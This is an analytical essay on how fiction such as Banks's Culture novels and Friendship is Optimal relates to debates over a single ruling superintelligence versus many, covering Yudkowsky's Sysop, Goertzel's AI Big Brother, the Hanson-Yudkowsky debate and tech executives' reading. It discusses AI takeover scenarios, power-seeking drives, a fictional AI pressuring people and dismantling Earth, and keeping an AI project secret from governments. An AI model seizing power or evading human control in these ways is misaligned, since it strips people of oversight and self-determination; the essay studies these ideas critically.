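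If defence wins, neither aggressors nor rescuers can get into a polis. The ruler of a "hell polis" could then create trillions of people and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. Yudkowsky thought this was worse than the risk of war.

A Sysop removes both problems because it lies underneath every community. People could still live under rules of their own choosing, with a layer of software on top that he calls a "Sysop skin", but any attempt to build a torture chamber or a weapon aimed at the neighbours would fail. He imagines that the Sysop would stay invisible to somebody who hates interference until that person tried to turn some matter into a laser pointed at someone else's house and got an "illegal operation" error. On arrival, the Sysop would offer each living person a choice between staying on Earth and uploading with a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

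To illustrate the card argument, suppose that one new AI in a hundred is an aggressor. The chance that at least one has appeared is then 63 per cent after a hundred launches and 95 per cent after three hundred. A Sysop means drawing only one card, but everybody has to live with that card.

Yudkowsky was less worried about this than he should have been. He argued that people abuse power because they evolved to, and that a mind without this history needn't be corruptible. That may be right, but CelestAI does terrible things without being corrupted, by pursuing the goal she started with.

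Yudkowsky also assumes that the good AIs would stay at home while an aggressor consumed everyone else. Banks's Minds don't, since they have Pest Control. A group of good AIs could agree to inspect every newcomer and still disagree about everything else. Together they could overrule anyone on this one matter, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that they had built part of a Sysop. To stop a hell polis they would need to build more of it, because somebody would have to look inside other minds, which the Culture forbids. Banks later took up this problem in *Surface Detail*, where several civilisations run virtual Hells for the dead. The Culture detests these Hells but hasn't shut them down.

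Yudkowsky wanted the AI itself, not its programmers, to decide whether there should be a Sysop, based on what it found to be true. He predicted that a benevolent AI would choose a Sysop, but if it concluded that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, it would set up many independent civilisations instead. The first AI would still hold the power in either case, because it would decide whether there would be one ruler.

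The Sysop idea drew criticism on the Extropians list, where people discussed using technology to overcome human limits. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, an exchange from September 2000, a critic addressed as "'gene" asks how a Sysop could foresee the long-term effects of anything, and complains of endless descriptions of "how wonderful the sysop will be". The reply is that one can predict that the Sun won't explode, or cross a street safely, without predicting everything.

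### Prime Intellect came too late

The Sysop closely resembles Prime Intellect. Both rebuild the physical world, give people a new existence inside a computer and step in when one person tries to harm another. A reader who encounters both might well assume the novel came first and inspired the proposal.

Williams wrote the novel first, in 1994, but only a few friends saw it before it went online, and accounts differ on whether he also looked for a publisher. The website Kuro5hin published it in 2002, and Slashdot, a large technology site, reviewed it in February 2003. By then Yudkowsky had been defending the Sysop for more than two years. He could have learned of the novel earlier only through one of those friends, and there is no evidence that he did.

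No post on SL4, the mailing list that Yudkowsky ran for people already used to such ideas, appears to discuss the two together. A passing mention would be easy to miss in so large an archive, but even a long discussion after 2002 couldn't change the order of events. The documented borrowing goes the other way, since Williams took terms such as "Seed AI" from the Singularity theorists for his later commentary.

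Yudkowsky and Williams may have had the same idea separately, perhaps after reading the same books. Both were reacting against Asimov's laws. Yudkowsky rejected rules imposed on an AI against its wishes and wanted the AI to wish to be benevolent, while Williams wrote a novel about how such rules go wrong. Williams also ends his commentary with the closing words of Asimov's story "The Last Question", in which a long line of computers leads to one that outlasts the universe and starts another. An older story like that could have inspired both writers' machines, but this is a guess. The idea of a computer in charge of everything was common enough by 1994 that neither writer needed a particular source.

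### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast an AI would improve. In *Re: \`friendly AI' research*, a message of October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel expected an AI to grow more intelligent slowly and keep working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that a careful designer should prepare for one. The speed affects how long an AI would exist alongside others of comparable power, because a very rapid rise would soon leave it with none.

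In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) moved towards a starker choice between two strong options. An "AI Buddha" would repeatedly rewrite itself and become vastly superintelligent, guided by a principle of maximising happiness, growth and choice. An "AI Big Brother" would be only somewhat cleverer than people and would not try to improve itself. It would keep the peace and stop anybody from building dangerous technology, including a rival AI.

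Big Brother is a singleton by design. Goertzel thought it would be the easier of the two to build, because a machine that stays the same is less likely to lose its goals than one that keeps changing. He acknowledged that it might need methods such as scanning brains across the world for thoughts about self-improving AI. But he also thought life under it could be close to utopia, with no poverty and with small city-states where like-minded people lived as they chose. His practical worry was that whichever power built it first would probably build it to serve itself.

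The Buddha is harder to classify. Goertzel says much less about what would stop other AIs from arising beside it, and at one point he suggests that people might create many different AIs and let them develop in different directions. So his choice is more between a fixed mind and a changing one than between one mind and many. He prefers the Buddha but thinks it riskier, and he recommends moving towards it slowly, perhaps under a steward that combines an AI with the thoughts of people everywhere.

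He thought an AI was unlikely to try to seize all the computing power in the universe unless somebody had programmed it to want power. Omohundro's argument about basic drives, four years later, contradicts this. If Omohundro is right, the goals of joy and growth give an AI as much reason to acquire more matter as any other goals do, and an AI Buddha might be no more willing than CelestAI to tolerate rivals.

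Goertzel does draw on fiction. He takes the word "Transcension" partly from Damien Broderick's novel of that name, in which a superhuman AI rules the Earth and finally uploads everybody so that it can move on. Broderick read a draft of the essay and corrected Goertzel's assumption that the people in the book were living in a simulation. Big Brother resembles the robots in Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, which protect people so thoroughly that people have no freedom left. Goertzel thinks the robots' tragic flaw was to value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all. His steward would avoid this flaw by giving free will at least equal weight.

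Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute, credits Williamson with much the same point. His timeline of ideas about AI risk lists Williamson's earlier story about these robots, "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which the machines follow an order to serve people and guard them from harm, interfere in everything and lobotomise those who resist. He says the story shows how fragile human values are when somebody tries to write them down as a machine's goals. He connects it with "perverse instantiation", a term from a then-forthcoming work by Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Both men treat Williamson's plot as an example of a bad goal, not as a reason to expect one ruler.

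### "A God to rule over us all"

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for much of late 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the forum's word for such a leap. Their sharpest exchange was about whether anybody had the right to attempt one.

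In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a reply to Hanson's post "Two Visions Of Heritage", Yudkowsky says he expects an AI that can improve itself to become vastly more capable, quickly by human standards. A processor that takes two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ in a week and nearly 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky considers this a narrow range, so he sees no particular reason for a process that depends on computing steps to finish at a pace people would find comfortable. (There is more reason if the process also depends on experiments or new chips, which don't speed up just because the thinking does.) He adds that his case doesn't depend on the leap taking only a week, and would still hold if it took two years.

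Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's description of the result as "a God to rule over us all". In his account, a Friendly AI would work out what human beings would want after thinking their values through, look for what had the most coherent support, and rewrite itself accordingly, rather than adopt its builders' values. He guessed that such an AI would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when nobody needed it. He argued that if this counts as a god, so does whatever now makes people grow old and die.

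Hanson, who evidently wrote the first comment, granted that these values might be superior but insisted that imposing them was still one person's choice. He added that many people would see the attempt to build a world-ruling AI "as an act of war against them". Yudkowsky answered that this was like calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. He thought that somebody who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as somebody who takes it all.

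He is right about the pie, but Hanson has the stronger argument about war. The other people at the table can see the slices, whereas a government that learns of a secret project to build the most powerful thing in the world can't see what values that thing will have, and would be reckless to take its builders' word. Another comment pointed out that if a two-year leap became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. The reply, addressed to "Robin", was that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Others asked what would happen when an insider threatened to go public unless the team changed the AI's values.

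This vanishing AI is also in tension with the Sysop of 2001. Yudkowsky had wanted a Sysop because people would keep building new AIs and one would turn out bad. If the ruling AI vanishes, that risk returns unless its rules enforce themselves. Rules that enforce themselves forever are still a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, even if no mind remains behind them. Vinge's Zones would be a fictional example if someone in the story's universe made them, but Yudkowsky's post names no science fiction. Its argument rests on ethics and guesses about computing. A commenter did bring up *Dr. Strangelove*, to say that a theory of Friendliness, like the film's doomsday machine, is no use if its owner keeps it secret.

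### Aslan and the Minds

The other 2008 post, *Amputation of Destiny*, is mainly about fiction. In it, Yudkowsky (2008) calls Banks "the one to beat" for anyone imagining a utopia and says that *The Player of Games* achieves greatness, but he argues that the Culture has the same flaw as Narnia.

In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help to defeat the White Witch, but the talking lion Aslan is mainly responsible and could have defeated her without them. Yudkowsky writes, "This story has an extra lion." The Minds play the same role in the Culture. Its citizens want to feel useful, so Banks has them help less advanced civilisations, but a Mind could do that better and faster. Yudkowsky adds that a life worth living shouldn't need to be justified by good works, and that anyone who finds meaning only in rescuing people will eventually have no one left to rescue.

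He asks readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds, and thinks most would prefer that life. He also thinks people alive now should have the chance to grow more intelligent, at whatever pace is good for them, before deciding what kinds of greater minds to create.

That raises the question of who would provide the health and the wealth. The post builds on two earlier ones. "Nonsentient Optimizers" describes a superintelligence that achieves goals but has no experiences and isn't a person. "Can't Unbirth a Child" argues that creating a new kind of person can't be undone. Yudkowsky concludes that a first superintelligence should be "knowably nonsentient" if possible. He also has a technical reason. An AI that models people in enough detail might create conscious ones by accident, and preventing this requires a test that can establish for certain that a computation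 is not a person. He suspects that it is easier to build a powerful optimizer that isn't a person than to devise that test.

Yudkowsky finds the same fault in Narnia, which has one lion, as in the Culture, which has an enormous number of Minds, so he isn't objecting to there being many. But his alternative, which removes the Minds and keeps the optimizer, does bear on whether there is one superintelligence or many. The world may look as if human beings run it, while the optimizer, which is not a person, could overrule them all. By the power test it would be a singleton. It might even have to be one, because something has to stop people from building Minds if they are to stay the main characters.

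The first commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people would grow at different rates, and that among six billion of them somebody's ideal pace would be "really really fast". If the optimizer allowed this, that person would soon overshadow everyone else. Holding that person back because the others weren't ready would be what the commenter called "an odd moral stance". A world can't both let everybody grow freely and stop anybody from overshadowing the rest, and the post doesn't say which goal should take priority.

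Another commenter thought that people need the Minds because somebody will always want to seize power and ruin things for everybody else. This is a good reason to have a powerful protector, but Yudkowsky's optimizer could protect people without being a person. The same commenter hoped that superintelligences would keep people around for trade, since two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Someone replied with an example of how this may fail. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If the matter in the human could become a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them, whereas the Mind and the human could make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade protects the weaker party only if the stronger one can't take it apart, and Earth is vulnerable for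 the same reason in *Accelerando*.

Another reader defended the Culture on its own terms, arguing that civilisations in Banks's universe commonly turn into something far greater by Subliming, and that the Culture consists of those who chose to stay behind. That would explain why its citizens don't become Minds. A second reader called Subliming a "big literary dodge" that lets Banks avoid the question of what self-improving minds would become. A third agreed, adding that it also removes the nearly all-powerful elder civilisations that should still be around. If they are right, the balance of power in Banks's galaxy lasts partly because anybody strong enough to upset it regularly leaves, as in Vinge's.

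### A story made from the forum's ideas

LessWrong clearly influenced *Friendship is Optimal*. Iceman published the story in 2012, four years after the debate with Hanson, and LessWrong readers helped edit it. He later took his example of an AI that mistakes smiles for happiness from Yudkowsky's essays, so he knew them well.

Much of the plot draws on ideas that were already in circulation there. In the post answering Hanson, Yudkowsky had warned that English sentences such as "make people happy" cannot describe a Friendly AI's values, and CelestAI's goal is a sentence of that kind. He had also warned that good intentions are common and that a single misstep could be fatal. Hanna means well and makes such a misstep. CelestAI's offer resembles the Sysop's, in that people may upload or stay on Earth. But the Sysop would leave Earth to those who stayed, and it would count a choice as free only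 if it respected the person's will. CelestAI wears people down until they say yes, then takes the planet apart after the last refusal. Iceman may not have had the 2001 proposal in mind, but his story shows what it could become if the builder got a definition or two wrong.

Bukal's advice to try the draft on outsiders supports the same conclusion. The forum's readers had argued about most of the draft's ideas for years and wouldn't have noticed which ones needed explaining.

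## The stories in the AI industry, and tests of whether fiction changes beliefs

When Yudkowsky criticised the Culture in 2008, hardly anybody had the money or the hardware to attempt a superintelligence. Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now have both, and all three have publicly praised Banks's Culture novels. Almost nothing they have said about the books concerns the number of minds, though if the books had taught them to expect one ruling mind or many, that might affect what their companies build.

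### Musk and the end of money

In June 2018 Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* contrasts that post with Musk's later politics. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, lands its boosters on drone ships named after starships in Banks's novels, including *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. Vice pointed out that the society in the novels looks a lot like the rule by AI that Musk had warned about.

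Musk now cites the Culture novels mainly when he talks about abundance. At the VivaTech conference in 2024, he guessed that AI would try to please people. He said the thinking part of the brain already works to keep the instincts happy, and AI might do the same for the thinking part. According to Quartz, he based this on the Culture. Business Today's *Elon Musk says robots will kill jobs and cash* (2025) reports that he cited the series at a US-Saudi forum that November, in a speech about a world where nobody has to work. On a podcast late that year, he said that money "disappears as a concept", and Fortune (2025) reported that he named the Culture as his best picture of such a world. In June 2026, when Musk's fortune was above a trillion dollars, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether money was losing its value just as he was becoming a multi-trillionaire, and Musk replied, "Yeah,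 pretty much" (Fortune, 2026).

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), Musk recommended the Culture books as the best vision of a future with AI that he had read. His interviewer, editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, had started *Excession* because of him, but she didn't find that future appealing because she thought the humans had no agency. Musk said they did. She called it minimal compared with the Minds', and he answered, "In their small way." When she added that Banks was a socialist whose political philosophy was very different from Musk's, he said he wasn't sure he entirely agreed. The exchange took about half a minute of the hour-and-a-half interview, and neither of them mentioned that the Culture has many Minds.

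Musk does want there to be several AI developers. He told Minton Beddoes that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He also proposed that the leading companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's new models for a week or two before release. He compared this plan to the American film industry, which rates its own films, and his reason for it was that companies are happy to point out a competitor's faults. Readers of *Excession* may think instead of the Minds who expose a conspiracy among other Minds.

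His plan would help keep several companies in the race, but it doesn't settle who would restrain a superintelligence. Musk thinks humans are unlikely to still be in control in ten years. If humans lose control, the companies' incentives would matter only if the machines still responded to the companies.

Another of Musk's arguments is closer to Banks's. He believes the most important thing for safety is to make AI truth-seeking and curious, because such an AI would "foster humanity". This has the same weakness as Banks's argument about boredom, because a curious machine may not find people interesting enough to keep. Musk didn't credit Banks with the idea and may have reached it himself.

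Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk traces some of his ideas about AI to other writers. Fortune (2023) highlights Robert Heinlein and Asimov, whose "Zeroth Law" forbids a robot to injure humanity or to stand by while it is injured. Prime Intellect's First Law protects individual people. A machine that protects humanity as a whole might have even more reason to take charge, because it could justify hurting some people to save the rest. In Asimov's later novels, robots who follow the Zeroth Law secretly steer human history. A reader who took a lesson about rulers from Asimov could therefore easily come away with the idea of a single ruler, although Musk draws no such lesson in the passages Fortune quotes.

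### Amodei and the game of Azad

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay about the good that powerful AI could do, ends with a lesson from Banks's *The Player of Games*. In the novel, Gurgeh, who comes from the Culture, visits an empire that chooses its leaders through a game so complex that people's play reflects their politics. Gurgeh beats the emperor, and Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a contest designed by a ruthless society.

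He says this is because such values are the sum of many small decisions that are hard to argue with. Almost everyone would agree that children shouldn't die of a disease that somebody can prevent. It is then easy to agree that every child deserves the same protection, and that everyone should work together to provide it. Amodei thinks such ideas tend to bring people "onto the same side" and lead, at least as a statistical tendency, to democracy and the rule of law, and that AI would get humanity there sooner.

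This is a lesson about values. Amodei's two paragraphs about Banks never mention the Minds, which is strange in an essay about AI. If everybody ended up on the same side, the result would resemble Bostrom's singleton by convergence. Amodei doesn't suggest that anything would enforce those values, or that AIs would need to share them.

The novel also supports him less well than his summary suggests. Gurgeh thinks he is there to play a game, but Contact sent him to bring down the empire, and the drone accompanying him has been deceiving him about its abilities. The Culture's technology is so far ahead of the empire's that the Culture would win a war. Its values do win on the board, but only with a great deal of help from superintelligences, and because Banks wrote the story that way.

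Amodei admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule against bringing in science fiction. He defends the genre as one of the few sources of ambitious thought experiments about the future, but regrets that it is so closely tied to one narrow subculture. He also argues for his values without relying on the novel, so the essay would lose little if he cut the passage.

Amodei says much more about who should hold power in another part of the essay, which doesn't mention Banks. He proposes that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI by securing its supply of chips, building quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that joined. He hopes its opponents would eventually do better by giving up the competition. If the coalition acted as one agent and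 could keep every rival down, it would be a singleton run by human governments. Amodei's goal is less ambitious. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", and in 1991 the United States was far stronger than any other country but couldn't overrule Russia, which had nuclear weapons.

Another reader, a critic on the blog Continuations, sees "a deep longing for a submission to gods" beneath the essay's reasoned surface, and cites its closing passage on the Culture as part of the evidence. The title gives this reading some support, since it comes from the poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". But Amodei says repeatedly that people will have to fight for democracy because AI won't deliver it automatically, and someone who longed to submit would be unlikely to insist on that. His follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which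 a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to aliens. She would ask how they survived their own technological adolescence. Her question is about whether a civilisation survives, which it could do under one power or many.

### Hassabis, Altman and a list of five links

Hassabis has praised the Culture series warmly without saying much about how the Culture works. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes him from a 2018 post and two podcasts. He called the series "brilliant", "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning one after AI has matched human intelligence in general. In 2020 he said that it showed the universe after humanity had built AI and was coexisting with it. These remarks don't show which part of the series influenced him, whether the idea of many Minds, the Orbitals or the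 humour.

Articles about Banks regularly mention two other executives. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was planning a television version of the novels, which it later cancelled. These are statements of taste, and in them neither man drew a lesson from the books.

The evidence about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is much weaker. Boucher and McAvan's abstract lists him among those who have declared a preference for Banks, but the article itself cites only commentators who compare OpenAI's plans to the Culture. Diário de Notícias' *A “Cultura” de amanhãs pós-escassez vendida por Musk e outros 'technolords'*, a Portuguese opinion piece, says that he cites the Culture "implicitly" when he talks about abundance and optional work. That standard is too broad to show Banks's influence,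 because it would include anyone who expects robots to do most of the work. In July 2026, after Altman said that the singularity had already arrived, Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* used his remark to introduce a reading list that included *Accelerando* and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a connection Altman himself didn't make.

A better case is George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company Comma.ai. In July 2023 he included Williams's novel in a list called "Five links that shaped how I think", according to the recommendation site upcarta. Hotz explicitly claims that the book influenced him, which few of the others do, and the book is about a single ruler. But he doesn't explain in the entry what he learned from it. It could have been that one ruler is likely, that fixed rules are dangerous or that immortality is dull.

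### Why would billionaires like a socialist utopia?

Geoff Boucher and Emily McAvan, who study literature at Deakin University in Australia, have made the most ambitious attempt to explain these tastes. Their article appeared in February 2026 in tripleC, a journal of critical research on communication and capitalism. They draw on executives' posts and interviews, journalism about them, political theory and several of the Culture novels, but they did not interview any of the executives.

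They start from what they see as the ideology of Silicon Valley, which values enormous numbers of future lives, many of them digital. They take a figure of 10⁵⁸ such lives from Bostrom and divide the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive in the middle of this century by it. Today's population then counts for one part in 10⁴⁸ of the total. Anyone who reasoned this way could justify almost any harm now for a slightly better chance of that future. (Bostrom's number is an estimate of what might be possible, and a person can accept it without accepting the conclusion.)

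Second, AI developers expect a difficult period of lost jobs and political trouble, followed by abundance once superintelligence arrives. Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture makes this sequence easier to accept by giving the promised future a humane and attractive form. Special Circumstances, which does the Culture's dirty work, then suggests that good people may do terrible things to reach that future. Boucher and McAvan compare Special Circumstances with legal theorist Carl Schmitt's "state of exception", in which a ruler suspends the law to deal with an emergency.

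They call the books "ideological readymades", images that the executives can use to justify plans they already have. They don't think the executives are trying to turn novels into fact.

The first half of Boucher and McAvan's argument is persuasive, and Musk's interview five months later fits it almost exactly. When Minton Beddoes pressed him about people who would lose their jobs and a possible revolution, he admitted that the road would be bumpy, compared today's workers with the human "computers" who once calculated bank interest, and then recommended the Culture novels.

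The part about Special Circumstances has far less evidence behind it. The article quotes no executive mentioning the organisation. Musk named the company that manages his money Excession, from which Boucher and McAvan infer that he sees himself as an enigmatic higher intelligence manipulating everybody else. He may simply have liked the book, which he recommended on Twitter in 2019.

They also make mistakes that matter in an argument about careless reading. They claim that Amodei admires the Culture's values because the Culture uses AI to bypass competition and violence, but he says the values win because each small step towards them is hard to dispute. They describe Musk's drone ships as rockets and trace their names to *Excession* instead of *The Player of Games*. They also say that a marshal fires the shot that kills the emperor in *The Player of Games*, but in Banks's novel the emperor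 fires at Gurgeh and is killed when the shot comes back.

Boucher and McAvan mostly write about "the ASIs" (artificial superintelligences) as if they were a single governing class. They describe how the Minds of *Excession* split into two camps, but they don't ask whether such a split protects anyone. That is a serious omission, because the plotters in the novel do just what Boucher and McAvan fear, and other Minds oppose them. If the Culture had a single Mind, nobody could have exposed the plot.

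### The case that they understood Banks

Boucher and McAvan call the executives' view of Banks a simplistic misreading. But they conclude that libertarian billionaires can use the novels because the novels do present machines as the equals or superiors of people, which would make the executives' view partly right.

Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, makes a similar concession. He mentions the standing joke that technology billionaires use warnings as instruction manuals, and says this case is more complicated because the Culture really is the automated utopia Musk describes. But he thinks Musk's class prevents him from seeing something else in the Culture.

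The historian Niall Ferguson goes further and blames Banks. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson (2026) treats Musk as a faithful reader of an author who was wrong about the future, and tells his own readers to expect messy, unintended consequences instead of effortless abundance. He overstates his case when he says that Musk explicitly acknowledged getting his ideas about AI's effects straight from Banks. In the interview, Musk recommended the books as the best picture of the future, which doesn't show that he got his ideas from them.

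Banks's admirers mostly read him correctly. His citizens have no money and need no jobs, as Musk says. Musk has also grasped the less flattering part, which is that Banks thought of the humans aboard a starship as partly pets. When Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he had once feared people would at best become AI's pet Labradors, he replied that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures".

Musk's case is weaker on politics. Banks was an avowed socialist, and his Culture began when ships and habitats broke away from states and companies. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* puts Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX above 80 per cent. Musk says that he needs this control to pursue long-term goals, and that it will stop mattering once AI is in charge. The Culture's founders broke away without waiting for AI to make ownership irrelevant. But a reader can understand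 a novel and reject its author's politics, so this shows only that Musk is selective.

Musk leaves out the citizens' freedom to move from one Mind to another, which does much to make rule by Minds tolerable. He told Minton Beddoes that people could no more expect to control a far superior AI than chimpanzees could expect to control humans. That comparison applies equally to one AI or a thousand, and in neither case does it include a way to leave.

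### Asking researchers what they read

Famous people who volunteer a favourite book are a poor sample of the field. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard took a more systematic approach in *What AI researchers read*, interviewing twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They found that literature played a part in six areas: choosing research topics, choosing careers, forming communities, communicating with the public, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop together.

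Fiction could affect beliefs about one mind or many through the last of these, but the six categories record how researchers use literature, not what they believe about the number of AIs. The study was a pilot, and twenty people are too few to reliably detect the influence of a particular novel. If a book had shaped the thinking of one researcher in ten, there would still be a 12 per cent chance that it had shaped none of the twenty. For a book that had shaped one in twenty, the chance would be 36 per cent.

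The study also relies on what people remember and choose to report. A researcher may forget the story that gave them an idea, or credit a respectable novel with an idea that came from a film. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell*, an article about the interviews, Dillon (2022) thinks fiction foreshadows inventions only occasionally. She is more interested in how reading and viewing give structure to research. That sort of influence may be real but hard for the researcher to notice.

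People had remarked on the link between AI and science fiction for decades, but there was little earlier research on it. In *AI & SF?*, McCarty (2022) was still looking for comprehensive studies, and he quoted Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's observation that empirical studies had been lacking.

Letters and notes from the time don't depend on later memories, and they can show that somebody read a book before proposing an idea, and sometimes what they thought of it. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. Studying one person this way takes years, and few of today's executives have opened their papers. The public archives of the SL4 and Extropians mailing lists provide similar evidence about Yudkowsky and his critics, so the order of events is much clearer for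 the Sysop than for anything at OpenAI.

Researchers can't tell from interviews or archives how much a book *changed* someone's belief, because they would need to know what that person would have thought without it. They could estimate the effect on a group by randomly assigning people to read a story with one superintelligence, a similar story with many, or something unrelated, and later asking them how likely each outcome is. Real novels would make poor materials because they differ in more than the number of minds. *Excession* and *Friendship is Optimal* also differ in humour, length and treatment of people, and any of these could cause a difference between the groups. A better approach would be to write one short story in four versions, with one mind or several, and with people flourishing or displaced. Researchers could then also test whether readers infer the number of rulers from how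 the story treats people.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose half of all readers already expect many minds, and the story raises this to 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each of two groups. Detecting an effect twice as large would take about 390 in each. They should also ask participants again some months later, because a view that fades within a week is unlikely to affect how anyone builds AI. They would still be testing a single short story on adults, whereas Hassabis called a whole series formative.

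### Influence, common sources and taste

If a survey found that Banks's admirers were more likely than other people to expect many superintelligences, that would not show that the novels had persuaded them, because people also choose books that suit them.

If 500 people who expect many superintelligences and 500 who expect one all try a Culture novel, 40 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second might become fans. Two-thirds of the 300 fans would then expect many superintelligences, even if the book hadn't changed anyone's mind. A survey that measured views and tastes once, at the same time, couldn't tell whether the book had influenced its readers or their existing views had affected whether they liked it.

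The match might also come from a common source. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge quoted him in his 1993 essay, which many people who discussed superintelligence online knew well. A novelist and an engineer who both start from Good may each arrive at a machine that quickly outgrows everyone else, without having read each other. Space habitats are a similar case. Diário de Notícias reports that Banks's Orbitals influenced Bezos's plans for people to live in giant structures in space. But Bezos has also credited the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who promoted such structures in the 1970s, before the first Culture novel came out.

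Arbitrary details are better evidence of influence than broad ideas, because two people are unlikely to invent the same one. Musk took the name of a landing platform, *Of Course I Still Love You*, from Banks's Culture novels, along with the term "neural lace", for a device that links a brain to a computer. That doesn't show that his larger ideas came from the novels too. The idea that several powerful companies should keep one another in check is much older than the Culture, and he could have got it from anyone who worries about monopolies.

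People may also reach a view for other reasons and then look for a book that makes it attractive, as Boucher and McAvan's readymades suggest. Musk's history fits this explanation better than the idea that the books simply shaped his views. In 2018 he declared himself Banks's kind of anarchist. In 2023 he signed a call to slow AI down, and in 2025 he still put the chance that robots would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. By July 2026 he had decided to "look on the bright side", because he could see no way to stop the technology. Banks had died in 2013 and there were no new Culture novels in those years, so something other than the books must have changed Musk's mood.
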